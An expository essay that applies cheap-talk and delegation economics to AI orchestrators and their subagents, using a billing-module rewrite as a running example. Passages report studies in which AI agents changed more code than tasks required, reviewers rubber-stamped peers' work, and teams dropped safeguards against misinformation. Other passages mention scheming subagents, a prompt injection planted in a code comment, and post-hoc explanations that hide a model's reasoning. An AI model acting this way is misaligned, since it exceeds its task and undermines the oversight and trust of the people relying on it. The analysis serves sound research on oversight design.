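# When an orchestrating AI model should let its subagents decide and when it should only ask their advice

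## What separates authority from advice in a system of subagents?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using software tools to read files, run commands or search the web. Several agents often work on a large task at once. One model, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and is responsible for the whole, while each subagent works on one part. A subagent soon has information about its part that the orchestrator lacks. The orchestrator can give the subagent authority, which is the right to choose an action and carry it out without approval, or it can request advice, which is a report or recommendation, and make the choice itself. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the human version of this problem, in which a manager depends on a better-informed subordinate.

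Suppose a company asks an orchestrator to adapt an old billing program to a new tax rule. A subagent reads the invoicing module, a few thousand lines of code, and the system must decide what fraction of it to rewrite, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The fraction should be small if the module has one bad function and large if every function assumes the old rule. The subagent can tell which is the case, but the orchestrator has only the company's request and whatever the subagent sends back.

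### From reporting to acting

A model can take into account only the text in its context window: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the results of its tools. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide to the programming agent Claude Code, describes subagents that each have their own context window, instructions, tools and permissions. A tool permission is a rule about which tools a subagent may use and which uses need approval. Claude Code's "Explore" subagent can search and read code but cannot edit it, so it could only advise on the invoicing module. The "general-purpose" subagent has every tool and could rewrite the module itself.

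Between those two lies a range of arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the subagent does | Who chooses the fraction |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Report facts | Lists the faults it found | Orchestrator |
| Recommend | Proposes a fraction, say 0.4 | Orchestrator |
| Act after approval | Prepares the rewrite and waits for a yes or no | Orchestrator, by accepting or refusing |
| Act within limits | Rewrites what it judges necessary, up to a cap such as 0.5 | Subagent, below the cap |
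| Act freely | Rewrites what it judges necessary | Subagent |

A subagent has authority when it is allowed to act within set limits without waiting for approval. If it must wait, it is still an adviser, even if it has already written all the code.

Working systems have settings close to most of these. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists modes in which Claude reads and then presents a plan, asks before most edits, edits files without asking, uses only tools approved in advance, or does nearly everything without asking. These modes mainly govern what Claude may do without asking a person, but a subagent's definition can also set one. OpenAI's Codex subagents inherit the limits of the session that started them. If a subagent needs fresh approval and the run has no way to ask for it, the action fails and the error goes back to the parent, so "act after approval" becomes "don't act".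 According to *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), research on orchestration deals mostly with when to delegate and to whom, and leaves largely open what the subagent may touch.

### Formal and real authority

The table shows who has the right to decide, which can differ from whose judgement prevails. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

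In their model, a boss and a subordinate investigate a set of possible projects. The boss has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she likes best. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because their interests partly overlap and a project chosen blindly could turn out very badly. The subordinate's judgement therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, although the boss always keeps the right to overrule. If an orchestrator fully understands one proposal in ten, and its subagents understand their own parts nine times in ten, the subagents have real authority in 81% of cases. Overload raises this figure, because a boss with too many matters to investigate learns less about each.

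In the extreme case, an orchestrator approves everything its subagents propose. The system is nominally "act after approval", but the subagents in effect act freely, and the approval step adds work without changing what they do.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 97% alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence that people approve small requests almost automatically, because the same people often push back when the question is large enough to be worth reading. Models that review other models show a similar weakness. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen,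 Zhu and colleagues, 2026), teams of Claude models built software and approved one another's work. The reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve, without checking for conflicts with their own work. In one run, a model approved a scheme that maximized misinformation in a news feed, although it had itself written a more balanced algorithm.

A subagent can also seem to have authority that it lacks. If an orchestrator lets a subagent edit freely but can reverse any edit, the orchestrator keeps formal authority, and the subagent's edits stand only as long as the orchestrator allows. Delegation in Aghion and Tirole's sense requires that the boss cannot overrule the subordinate. Economists call the ability to keep a promise not to overrule "commitment", and software can provide it by giving the orchestrator no way to undo the subagent's edits.

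### Why the subagent knows more

Real authority lies with whoever has the information, so it matters how durable the subagent's information advantage is. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that delegation itself creates this advantage. (In economics, a principal is a party that hands a task to an agent whose knowledge or conduct it cannot fully observe.) They reason that subagents take in material through their own prompts, tools and searches, and that this material does not automatically reach the orchestrator. They add that observing everything would take a lot of processing, because the orchestrator would have to go through every subagent's tool calls, documents and reasoning. Some information relevant to the task therefore stays with the subagent.

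Reviewing subordinates' work mostly takes up a human supervisor's time, but for a supervising model it mostly takes up the context window. The work of ten subagents may not fit into one orchestrator's window, and even when it does, models tend to lose track of information in long contexts. Claude Code is designed around this limit. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the orchestrator. A "fork" is a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, so it has the same information the orchestrator had, but the orchestrator still gets only the fork's final message.

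Rauba and colleagues doubt that an orchestrator can learn how a subagent reached its answer from its reasoning trace, the written steps a model produces before answering. The orchestrator often does not receive the trace, the explanation it gets instead may be one the subagent composed afterwards, and even a full trace may leave out the considerations that produced the answer. Models may also come to do more of their reasoning in internal numerical states, with no words to read.

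They also name the opacity of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, as a source of private information. This example fits less well because a subagent can't read its own weights either, so they aren't information that it has and the orchestrator lacks. Opaque weights do hide what kind of subagent the orchestrator is dealing with, particularly which way the subagent's choices are biased.

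Rauba and colleagues address the objection that better technology will let orchestrators see everything. They argue that an orchestrator could see a subagent's internal states without understanding them, and that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring took no effort. The second argument is stronger, because an orchestrator that reads the whole invoicing module to check the subagent's account of it has repeated the subagent's reading.

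The orchestrator can also have information that the subagent lacks. A subagent that starts fresh has not seen the orchestrator's conversation with the company, so it may have found every fault in the module without having been told that the company plans to retire the module next month.

### Where bias comes from

Superior knowledge would be harmless if the subagent used it exactly as the orchestrator would. Bias, written b, is the distance between the action the subagent prefers and the one the orchestrator would prefer if it knew the same facts. A subagent is biased if its choices are consistently too high or too low, even if it has no desires. Rauba and colleagues mainly consider scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, but more ordinary causes can also produce bias.

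A subagent with a narrow instruction may not account for constraints on the whole task. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, a managing model split the work into pieces, and constraints it did not write into a piece tended to be lost. Claude models working alone on a news recommender mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards against misinformation, but teams almost always left the safeguards out. In the billing example, a subagent instructed to "make this module pass the new tax tests" has no reason to limit how much unfamiliar code the company's staff will have to review.

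Training can also leave a model with a habit of changing more than the task requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs and asked models to repair them. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew the smallest possible repair and could measure how much more of the program each successful repair changed. On a scale where 1 is roughly the whole program, the average excess was 0.195. This is nearly a measurement of b in the running example, with a positive sign. In one case, GPT-5.4 responded to a bug that needed a one-line fix by adding 60 lines, none of which the tests required. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess by about a third, to 0.131.

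It isn't clear that every coding subagent rewrites too much. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models in whole code repositories. They reverted each block of a patch separately and reran the tests to see whether the task needed it. On a standard set of Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but most of the extra lines were tests and documentation. On average, 89% of the code blocks in a model's patch were necessary, compared with 86% for developers. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three left more. When Goel and colleagues added behavioural checks that used the developer's patch as a reference, the models went from an average of 2.3 percentage points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind.

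The bias b depends on the model, the task and the orchestrator's goal. If the goal is the smallest patch, b is positive, since 11% of the code blocks were unneeded. If a human developer's patch would be good enough, b may be close to zero, or it may be positive or negative.

Somebody else may also have put the bias there. An attacker can plant text where the subagent will read it, such as the injected web pages and poisoned memories in the safety tests of *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026). For example, an attacker might add a comment to the invoicing module instructing any model that reads it to replace everything with a certain outside package. The subagent may also carry another owner's goals. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, describes "stacked delegation", in which an organization hands judgement to a model whose limits a vendor has already set in training. Prompts can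 change the model's recommendation only within those limits. Park compared an open-weight model before and after the training that instils a vendor's values, and found the later version much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it.

These causes need different remedies. An orchestrator can write a missing constraint into the instruction and can partly counteract a habit, but it can do very little about a vendor's training except choose another vendor.

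### Do copies of one model share goals?

In Claude Code, a subagent runs by default on the same model as the main conversation. One might object that two copies of one model have the same goals, so b is zero and they differ only in their information.

"The same model" can mean several things. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* distinguishes shared weights from shared context, shared memory, shared reward and a shared role in training. Shared weights may well produce similar goals. But the same weights can learn to behave differently when writing code than when criticizing it, if training rewarded the two roles differently and the model can distinguish them.

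Shen and colleagues tested the objection almost directly by comparing a single Claude model with a team of copies of it on the same 12 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but kept less closely to Anthropic's published standards of behaviour, even though the copies had identical weights. On the consulting tasks, the shortfall in adherence was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

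The objection still has some force. With the newer Opus 4.5, the consulting shortfall shrank to 0.05 and a similar shortfall on a hospital treatment task nearly disappeared, though the shortfall on the news recommender stayed at 0.14. Two GPT models mostly showed no such shortfall, but one of them scored low even when it worked alone and the other had trouble following the team's procedures. Treating b as zero may therefore be a fair approximation for some models and tasks.

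If an orchestrator and its subagent are copies of the same model and both tend to rewrite too much code, the subagent has no bias relative to the orchestrator in this respect, because the orchestrator would have made the same excessive choice. Letting the subagent decide therefore makes the result no worse by the orchestrator's standards. But the company still gets more new code than it wanted, however the two copies divide authority.

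### The decision as a model

The standard model of advice comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The simplest version of the model fits the billing example closely.

Let ω, the state, be the fraction of the module that the orchestrator would rewrite if it knew everything the subagent knows. Before any report, every value of ω between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The subagent knows ω. The orchestrator knows only the range, and also knows b. If the system ends up rewriting a fraction a, the losses are

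- for the orchestrator, (a − ω)²
- for the subagent, (a − ω − b)²

The orchestrator's ideal action is therefore ω and the subagent's is ω + b. Squaring makes small misses cheap and large ones expensive, and it treats rewriting too much and too little alike. Say ω is 0.30 and b is 0.10. The subagent would like to see 0.40 of the module rewritten, which would cost the orchestrator 0.01. A rewrite of 0.50 would cost the orchestrator 0.04 and the subagent 0.01. (When ω is close to 1 the subagent's ideal passes 1, which makes no sense for a module; the mathematics allows it, and for small b it matters little.)

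Under authority, the subagent chooses the value of a and the orchestrator cannot reverse the choice. Under advice, the subagent sends a message and the orchestrator chooses. If the message has no direct effect on either side's payoff, binds nobody and cannot be checked, economists call it cheap talk. Reporting a fact differs from making a recommendation only when the orchestrator can check the fact. When it can't, "I found faults in 40% of the functions" is equivalent to "The right fraction is 0.40".

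Assuming that the orchestrator knows b is optimistic, because measurements of over-editing disagree widely, but it helps show the problem with advice. If the orchestrator took every report at face value, a subagent that found ω to be 0.30 would do best to report 0.40. An orchestrator that knows this has reason to discount the reports it receives.

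## How much can an orchestrator learn from a biased subagent's advice?

The orchestrator cannot recover the truth by discounting the reports. Suppose b is 0.12 and the subagent finds ω to be 0.30. It would report 0.42 to an orchestrator that believed it, 0.54 to one that subtracted 0.12 from every report, and 0.66 to one that subtracted 0.24. The subagent overstates more when the orchestrator discounts more, so no discount is stable.

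An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Crawford and Sobel showed that no equilibrium of this game reveals ω exactly unless b is zero. With a positive bias, the subagent can credibly report at most which of a few intervals contains ω.

### How a vague report can be honest

Suppose the subagent can send only "small job" or "large job", and the orchestrator at first takes these to mean that ω is below or above one half. It then rewrites 0.25 of the module after "small" and 0.75 after "large", because the midpoint of an interval gives the lowest expected squared error when every value in the interval is equally likely. A subagent that finds ω to be 0.45 should send "small", but it sends "large" because its preferred share is 0.57, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. It sends "large" whenever ω is above 0.38.

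An orchestrator that expects this takes "small" to mean 0 to 0.38 and "large" to mean 0.38 to 1, so it rewrites 0.19 or 0.69. In response, the subagent lowers its switching point to 0.32. Further rounds of adjustment lower it to 0.29, then 0.275, and it settles at 0.26.

At that point the orchestrator rewrites 0.13 after "small" and 0.63 after "large". A subagent that finds ω to be exactly 0.26 would like 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions, so it is indifferent between the two messages. The subagent prefers to send "small" for any smaller ω and "large" for any larger ω, so the orchestrator interprets both messages correctly.

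Because the messages are vague, the subagent can't overstate ω by only a little. Suppose it finds ω to be 0.20, and its ideal decision is 0.32. The true message leads the orchestrator to choose 0.13, which is 0.19 too low for the subagent. The only available overstatement leads the orchestrator to choose 0.63, which is 0.31 too high, so the subagent does better by sending the true message.

### The general solution

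Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form. The subagent's ideal action rises with ω, so if it prefers the higher of two actions at one value of ω, it also prefers it at every larger value. The values of ω that lead to the same action therefore form an unbroken interval. (Their original proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected it, and the theorem stands.)

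The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) give a short argument that the number of intervals must be finite. For any two neighbouring actions, there is a value of ω at which the subagent is indifferent between them. The lower action cannot be above that value, because the subagent brings it about only when ω is smaller, and by the same reasoning the higher action cannot be below it. The subagent's ideal at that value, ω + b, also lies between the two actions, so they must be at least b apart. Only finitely many actions that far apart fit between 0 and 1.

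The lengths of the intervals follow from the subagent's indifference at each boundary. Let two neighbouring intervals have lengths p and q and meet at the point t. The orchestrator's actions are the midpoints, t − p/2 and t + q/2. A subagent that finds ω to be exactly t wants t + b, and it is indifferent only if t + b lies halfway between those actions:

- t + b = t + (q − p)/4, so q = p + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The lower intervals are shorter because saying that little needs rewriting goes against the subagent's bias, so the orchestrator can trust a more precise report.

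If there are N intervals, their lengths must add up to 1. This fixes the length of the lowest one:

- lowest length = 1/N − 2b(N − 1)

That length has to be positive, which limits N. As *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) sets out, two intervals require b to be below 1/4, three require it to be below 1/12, and four below 1/24. In general, the largest possible number is

- N(b) = the smallest integer not below −1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)

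The orchestrator's expected loss also follows from the lengths. In an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12, and ω falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Adding up ℓ³/12 over all the intervals gives

- L(b) = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

where N is N(b). The first term is the loss that N equal intervals would leave, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths.

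When b is 0.12, the expression for N(b) gives 1.60, which rounds up to 2. Three intervals are impossible because the lowest would have a negative length, 1/3 − 0.48. With two intervals, the lowest has length 1/2 − 0.24 = 0.26, so the intervals are [0, 0.26] and [0.26, 1] and the actions are 0.13 and 0.63, as before. The loss is 1/48 + 0.0144 = 0.0352. About 96% of it comes from the upper interval, where "large job" can mean anything from about a quarter of the module to all of it.

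Without a report, an orchestrator would rewrite half the module and expect a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833. This subagent's advice removes a little over half of that loss.

The table gives the solution for other biases. The intervals and losses in the first four rows come from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026), which uses them as a benchmark for language models. The last two rows follow from the same formulas. The typical error is the square root of the loss.

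| Bias b | Intervals | Their lengths | Orchestrator's loss | Typical error |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 rising to 0.263 | 0.0033 | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 | 0.11 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.16 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100, 0.900 | 0.0608 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.29 |

Even a small bias makes the subagent's advice much less informative. When b is 0.01, the two sides disagree over only one hundredth of the module, yet the orchestrator's typical error is nearly six times that. For small biases, the loss is roughly b/3.

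The orchestrator learns nothing from the subagent's advice when b is 1/4 or more. As b rises towards 1/4, the lower interval shrinks to nothing and the two actions approach 0 and 0.5. At b = 1/4, even a subagent that finds nothing wrong with the module wants a quarter of it rewritten, which is halfway between those actions. For any ω above 0, it prefers the higher action, so it would send "large" in practically every case.

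The over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured is in the range where this matters. If b were 0.195, their average excess, the orchestrator could distinguish only values below 0.11 from values above it, with a loss of 0.059. If b were 0.131, the average after they asked models to preserve the original code, the loss would be 0.038. The comparison is rough, because their figure is an average over many repairs and b is a constant preference. But it suggests that one sentence in a subagent's instructions could make its advice noticeably more useful.

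The subagent also loses from its bias. In the two-interval equilibrium, the average rewrite is 0.50, the same as the average of ω, so the subagent's bias does not get it larger rewrites on average. Its expected loss is L(b) + b², or 0.0496. If it could commit to reporting ω exactly, and the orchestrator believed it, its loss would be only b², or 0.0144. Both sides would gain from this commitment, but the subagent cannot make it through cheap talk.

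### Which equilibrium to expect

N(b) is the largest possible number of intervals, and there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number. With a single interval, the messages carry no information, which economists call babbling. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) explains that this equilibrium always exists because the receiver can choose the best action given what it knew beforehand, whatever the message. If the orchestrator ignores all reports, the subagent has no reason to make them informative, and the orchestrator is right to ignore uninformative reports. At b = 0.12 there are thus two equilibria, with a loss of 0.0352 for two intervals and 0.0833 for one.

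Crawford and Sobel favoured the most informative equilibrium, partly because both sides prefer it on average before the subagent learns ω, and partly because an efficient outcome is a natural one to settle on. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, found the appeal to average benefit unconvincing, because the subagent's preference between equilibria depends on the ω it has learned. If ω is 0.38, for example, the subagent wants exactly half the module rewritten. It gets that under babbling, but 0.63 in the two-interval equilibrium.

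They proposed a different test, called "no incentive to separate". Consider a subagent that finds ω to be 0, the value that a subagent with an upward bias is least inclined to report. An equilibrium passes if this subagent does at least as well as it would if the orchestrator knew that ω was 0. At b = 0.12, the subagent wants 0.12 rewritten. Babbling fails because it gives the subagent 0.50, while an orchestrator that knew the truth would rewrite nothing, which is much closer to 0.12. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it gives the subagent 0.13, almost exactly what it wants.

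For any b in this model, only the most informative equilibrium passes. An equilibrium fails when its lowest interval is longer than 4b, which is exactly when an equilibrium with one more interval exists.

Chen and colleagues offered several justifications for the test. In one, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver takes every message literally. In another, lying slightly reduces the sender's payoff. They considered equilibria in which the sender never sends a lower message for a higher state, and showed that as these chances or reductions shrink to zero, the equilibria that remain pass the test. It is plausible that language models are at least slightly honest and credulous, so the argument probably applies to subagents at least as well as it does to people.

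*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same equilibrium through learning. It assumes that both sides share an ordering of the messages, so that "large" never leads to a smaller rewrite than "small". If each side keeps adjusting to the other's latest strategy, the process ends at the most informative equilibrium wherever it starts. The adjustment from 0.50 down to 0.26 is one example. The process can also start from babbling, with the subagent always sending "large". If the orchestrator would take an unexpected "small" to mean that ω is 0, the switching point moves from 0 to 0.13, then to 0.195, and on towards 0.26.

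Models that share a natural language already have such an ordering. Learning is harder to count on, because an orchestrator that starts a new subagent for each task and keeps no record of earlier reports has nothing to learn from. L(b) is therefore best read as the lowest loss that cheap talk allows in equilibrium, and an orchestrator's actual loss could be higher.

### Assumptions that an orchestrator may not meet

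The orchestrator in the model knows b, but a real one usually has only a rough idea of it. Without the exact value, it cannot work out where the subagent switches from "small" to "large", so it cannot tell exactly what either message means.

The model also assumes a strategic reader, one that considers what a biased sender would gain from each message, but a language model may simply believe what it reads. With b at 0.12, a credulous orchestrator would receive reports of ω + 0.12 and act on them, as if it had let the subagent decide. Its loss would be 0.0144, less than half the strategic reader's. But it would lose much more with a large bias, such as one planted by an attacker.

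An orchestrator might instead learn from a record of past reports and outcomes. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that reporting in intervals is not the subagent's best strategy against a reader that has adapted to its messages. If a subagent always adds 0.12, such a reader learns to subtract 0.12 and recovers ω exactly. The subagent's loss is then 0.0144, compared with 0.0496 for reporting in intervals. This works only while the overstatement stays the same, since a subagent that noticed the correction could gain by adding 0.24. But how a model reports depends largely on its training and prompt, so its reporting may be steadier than that of a person who reconsiders the incentives each time.

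The subagent in the model sends only one message, but an orchestrator can ask follow-up questions. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Straight Talk* that long conversations allow better outcomes when b is between 1/8 and about 0.35. That range extends well beyond 1/4, where a single message becomes useless. For smaller biases, two rounds are enough to get the full benefit of talking.

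Repeated dealings can help even more. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies patient players who repeat the game and can renegotiate when cooperation breaks down. The sender can then tell the truth in exchange for the receiver moving at most half of b towards the sender's ideal. In the billing example, the orchestrator would rewrite at most 0.06 more than it wanted, for a loss of at most 0.0036. But this arrangement depends on the sender having future dealings to protect, and a subagent discarded after one report has none.

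The result also assumes that the orchestrator cannot check a report. An orchestrator can often run the tests or open some of the files, and even partial checks limit what a subagent can overstate without being caught.

Finally, the subagent in the model faces no penalty for lying. Developers train many language models to be honest, and that training may act like a penalty, though its strength is uncertain and could vary between models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines the case where the penalty is substantial. Senders still inflate their reports, but the receiver can work out the exact value of ω from the inflated figure when ω is low. When ω is high, senders run out of room to inflate and send the same messages as one another. An orchestrator could then learn exactly how much of the module needs rewriting when the job is small, and would remain unsure only about large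 jobs.

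## When does handing over the decision beat asking for advice?

An orchestrator that cannot get the exact value of ω from its subagent can still use it by letting the subagent choose. The subagent then rewrites ω + b of the module, which always misses the orchestrator's ideal by b, so the orchestrator's loss is b². The loss from advice is L(b), the lowest that cheap talk allows in equilibrium. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this kind of delegation with advice, and *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works out the comparison for squared losses and equally likely values of ω.

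| Bias b | Loss under authority, b² | Loss under advice, L(b) | Better for the orchestrator |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | Authority |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.0132 | Authority |
| 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0352 | Authority |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 | Authority |
| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | Keeping the decision |

Handing over the decision beats asking for advice whenever the subagent's advice would carry any information. If a report can distinguish two intervals, the loss from advice, L(b), is 1/48 + b², which is 1/48 more than the loss of b² from handing over the decision. With three or more intervals (N ≥ 3), L(b) also exceeds b², because the term b²(N² − 1)/3 alone is larger.

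Once b reaches 1/4, the subagent's advice carries no information, so the orchestrator has to guess, at a loss of 1/12. Handing over the decision gives a loss of b², which is smaller than 1/12 until b reaches 1/√12, or about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the orchestrator should therefore let the subagent decide, even though it would be right to ignore the subagent's advice. At b = 0.27, for example, the loss is 0.0729 if the subagent decides and 0.0833 if the orchestrator guesses. The subagent rewrites too much, but it rewrites more when a module needs more rewriting, whereas a guess of one half is the same for every module.

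The subagent also does better with authority, because it can always take its ideal action. At b = 0.12, its expected loss falls from 0.0496 to zero.

### Why a small bias harms advice more than action

If the subagent decides, its action is off by the bias b, but if it only advises, the bias accumulates across the intervals its messages can report, because each interval has to be 4b longer than the one below it. At b = 0.01, the longest interval is 0.263 long. An orchestrator that receives the highest message, which covers this interval, chooses its middle and can be wrong by 0.13, or thirteen times the bias.

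When the bias b is small, the loss is about b/3 under advice and b² under authority, so halving the bias halves the first loss and quarters the second. Zhu and colleagues measured over-editing at 0.195 by default and 0.131 after a request to preserve the original code. At those levels, the request would reduce the loss from 0.059 to 0.038 under advice and from 0.038 to 0.017 under authority. Both reductions are 0.021 because a report can distinguish two intervals at either level of bias, but this is only about a third of the loss under advice and more than half of the loss under authority.

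### How general the result is

Dessein showed that a principal prefers to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty. This result does not depend on squared losses or equally likely states. According to Ottaviani's summary, losses must be symmetric, so that overshooting and undershooting the ideal by the same amount are equally bad, and convex, so that each further step from the ideal adds at least as much loss as the last. The result then holds for a broad class of distributions if the bias is small enough.

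In the billing example, suppose the orchestrator already knows that ω is between 0.3 and 0.7. It can rewrite half the module and expect a loss of 0.4²/12, or 0.0133. Delegating to a subagent with a bias of 0.12 would mean a loss of 0.12², or 0.0144, so the orchestrator should keep the decision, although it should have delegated to the same subagent when it knew nothing about ω.

The orchestrator may also be able to hand the decision to a third party, and Dessein identified cases in which a principal does best by giving control to such an intermediary. Suppose the subagent's bias is 0.25, which makes its advice to the orchestrator worthless, and a reviewing model's bias is 0.125. The reviewer's ideal decision differs from the subagent's by only 0.125, so the subagent can credibly tell the reviewer which of two intervals contains ω. The orchestrator's loss is 0.0521 if the reviewer decides,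 0.0625 if the subagent decides, and 0.0833 if the orchestrator decides. If the subagent's bias were 0.12, giving the decision to such a reviewer would never be better than giving it to the subagent.

### The temptation to correct

All of this assumes that the orchestrator lets the subagent's choice stand. Suppose b is 0.12, and a subagent that has found ω to be 0.30 prepares a rewrite of 0.42. An orchestrator that knows b can infer ω from the proposal and cut the rewrite back to 0.30, which reduces its loss from 0.0144 to zero. But a subagent that expects the cut will prepare a larger rewrite, just as it would inflate a report that it expected the orchestrator to discount. A proposal that the orchestrator can freely revise is only a message, so the expected loss returns to the cheap-talk level of 0.0352, more than double the loss when the subagent's choice stands.

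Correcting only some of the work has a similar effect. Ottaviani analysed an adviser who cannot tell which clients will follow the advice literally and which will correct for its bias. The same mathematics applies to an orchestrator that reviews a random share p of its subagents' rewrites and corrects them fully. The subagent's proposal becomes ω + b/(1 − p), if proposals can go that high. If the orchestrator reviews half the work, the subagent in the example proposes 0.54. The orchestrator cuts the reviewed rewrites to 0.30 and leaves the others 0.24 too large. Its average loss is b²/(1 − p), or 0.0288, which is twice what it would lose by never correcting anything. Reviewing more than about 59% of the work would be worse than asking for advice.

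These calculations are for a subagent that expects the orchestrator to correct its overstatements. If the subagent instead overstates out of fixed habit, the orchestrator can subtract the excess from the subagent's proposals, just as it can from its reports.

### Promises not to overrule

Bosses in human organizations face the same temptation to overturn decisions they have delegated. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that a boss can always do so, so formal authority exists only at the top and subordinates' decision rights are "loaned, not owned". A boss can still delegate informally by promising not to overturn subordinates' decisions, if breaking that promise would lose the boss more in the future than it gains today.

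Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, calculate when such a promise holds. Their setting resembles an orchestrator with disposable subagents, because a long-lived principal faces a new agent in every period. Each agent makes a recommendation, the principal decides, and everyone then learns the true state. If the principal ever overrules an agent against the promise, later agents stop trusting it and the parties go back to cheap talk for good. Let δ be the weight that the principal puts on the next task relative to the current one. For an orchestrator that has promised to approve everything, the promise holds if

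- b² ≤ (L(b) − b²) × δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the gain from overruling once, and the right side is the value of the trust the orchestrator would lose. In the billing example, δ must be at least 0.12 when b is 0.04, 0.41 when b is 0.12, and 0.66 when b is 0.20. δ can be read as the chance that another task of the same kind will follow, so an orchestrator with a modestly biased subagent can have reason to keep its word even when another such task is unlikely.

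The harder requirement is that each new agent has information about how the principal treated earlier ones. A subagent that starts with an empty context has this information only if someone provides it, and the orchestrator usually writes its prompt. The orchestrator could write "I have never overruled a subagent" even if that were false, so the statement is cheap talk. A record that the orchestrator cannot edit would be more convincing.

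A partly credible promise is still useful. Suppose the subagents' bias, b, is 0.12 and they trust the orchestrator to move its decision up to 0.04 from its own ideal toward theirs. Alonso and Matouschek show that the subagents then reveal as much as they would with a bias of 0.08. The subagents' report can distinguish three intervals instead of two, and the orchestrator's loss, including the loss from the concession, falls from 0.0352 to 0.0279.

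If subagents don't believe an orchestrator's promises, the orchestrator can give up formal authority altogether, for example by having no tool that reverses a subagent's edits. Alonso and Matouschek find that an irrevocable transfer of authority can benefit the principal only when its power to commit is weak. A principal that can keep its promises does better by retaining formal authority and promising to approve proposals up to a limit.

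An orchestrator can give up the power to fine-tune the rewrite and still keep the power to stop it. The subagent inflates its proposal because the orchestrator's response depends on the fraction proposed. A separate program that halts the work whenever the tests fail or the subagent touches customer records gives the subagent no reason to change that fraction. A veto over the fraction itself is different. Dessein found that keeping this kind of veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

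The orchestrator can also bind itself by removing some of its own options. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) study a principal that can commit only to restricting the decisions it can take after hearing a report. Say b is 0.20 and the orchestrator can rewrite only 0.29 or 0.71 of the module. A subagent that finds ω to be 0.30 wants 0.50, which is halfway between the two, so it asks for the smaller rewrite when ω is below 0.30 and the larger one when ω is above. On average the orchestrator would like 0.15 after the first request and 0.65 after the second, and in each case the nearest option it has is the one the subagent asked for. Its loss is 0.0392, slightly below the 0.0400 from giving the subagent full authority and well below the 0.0608 from ordinary advice. So an orchestrator that would otherwise correct the subagent's requests can restrict its own options instead of handing over the decision,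 at least when the bias is fairly large.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Handing over the decision loses its advantage over asking for advice when there are only two possible actions and the orchestrator has no information of its own. In *Accept or Reject?*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) study a principal who must accept or reject a project and an agent who has imperfect evidence of whether it is good or bad. If the project is good, the agent gets an extra benefit b from acceptance, so b is now an amount of payoff rather than a distance between two actions.

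Suppose the company is considering an outside package to replace the invoicing module. A good package is worth 1 to the orchestrator, a bad one is worth −1, and this one has a 40% chance of being good. Without further information, the orchestrator would reject it. The subagent's evidence is a score between 0 and 1, and higher scores are more common for good packages. In the simplest version of the model, the density of scores s is 2s for good packages and 2(1 − s) for bad ones. If the orchestrator could see the score, it would accept the package if the score were above 0.6. With b at 0.5, the subagent prefers to accept it if the score is above 0.5.

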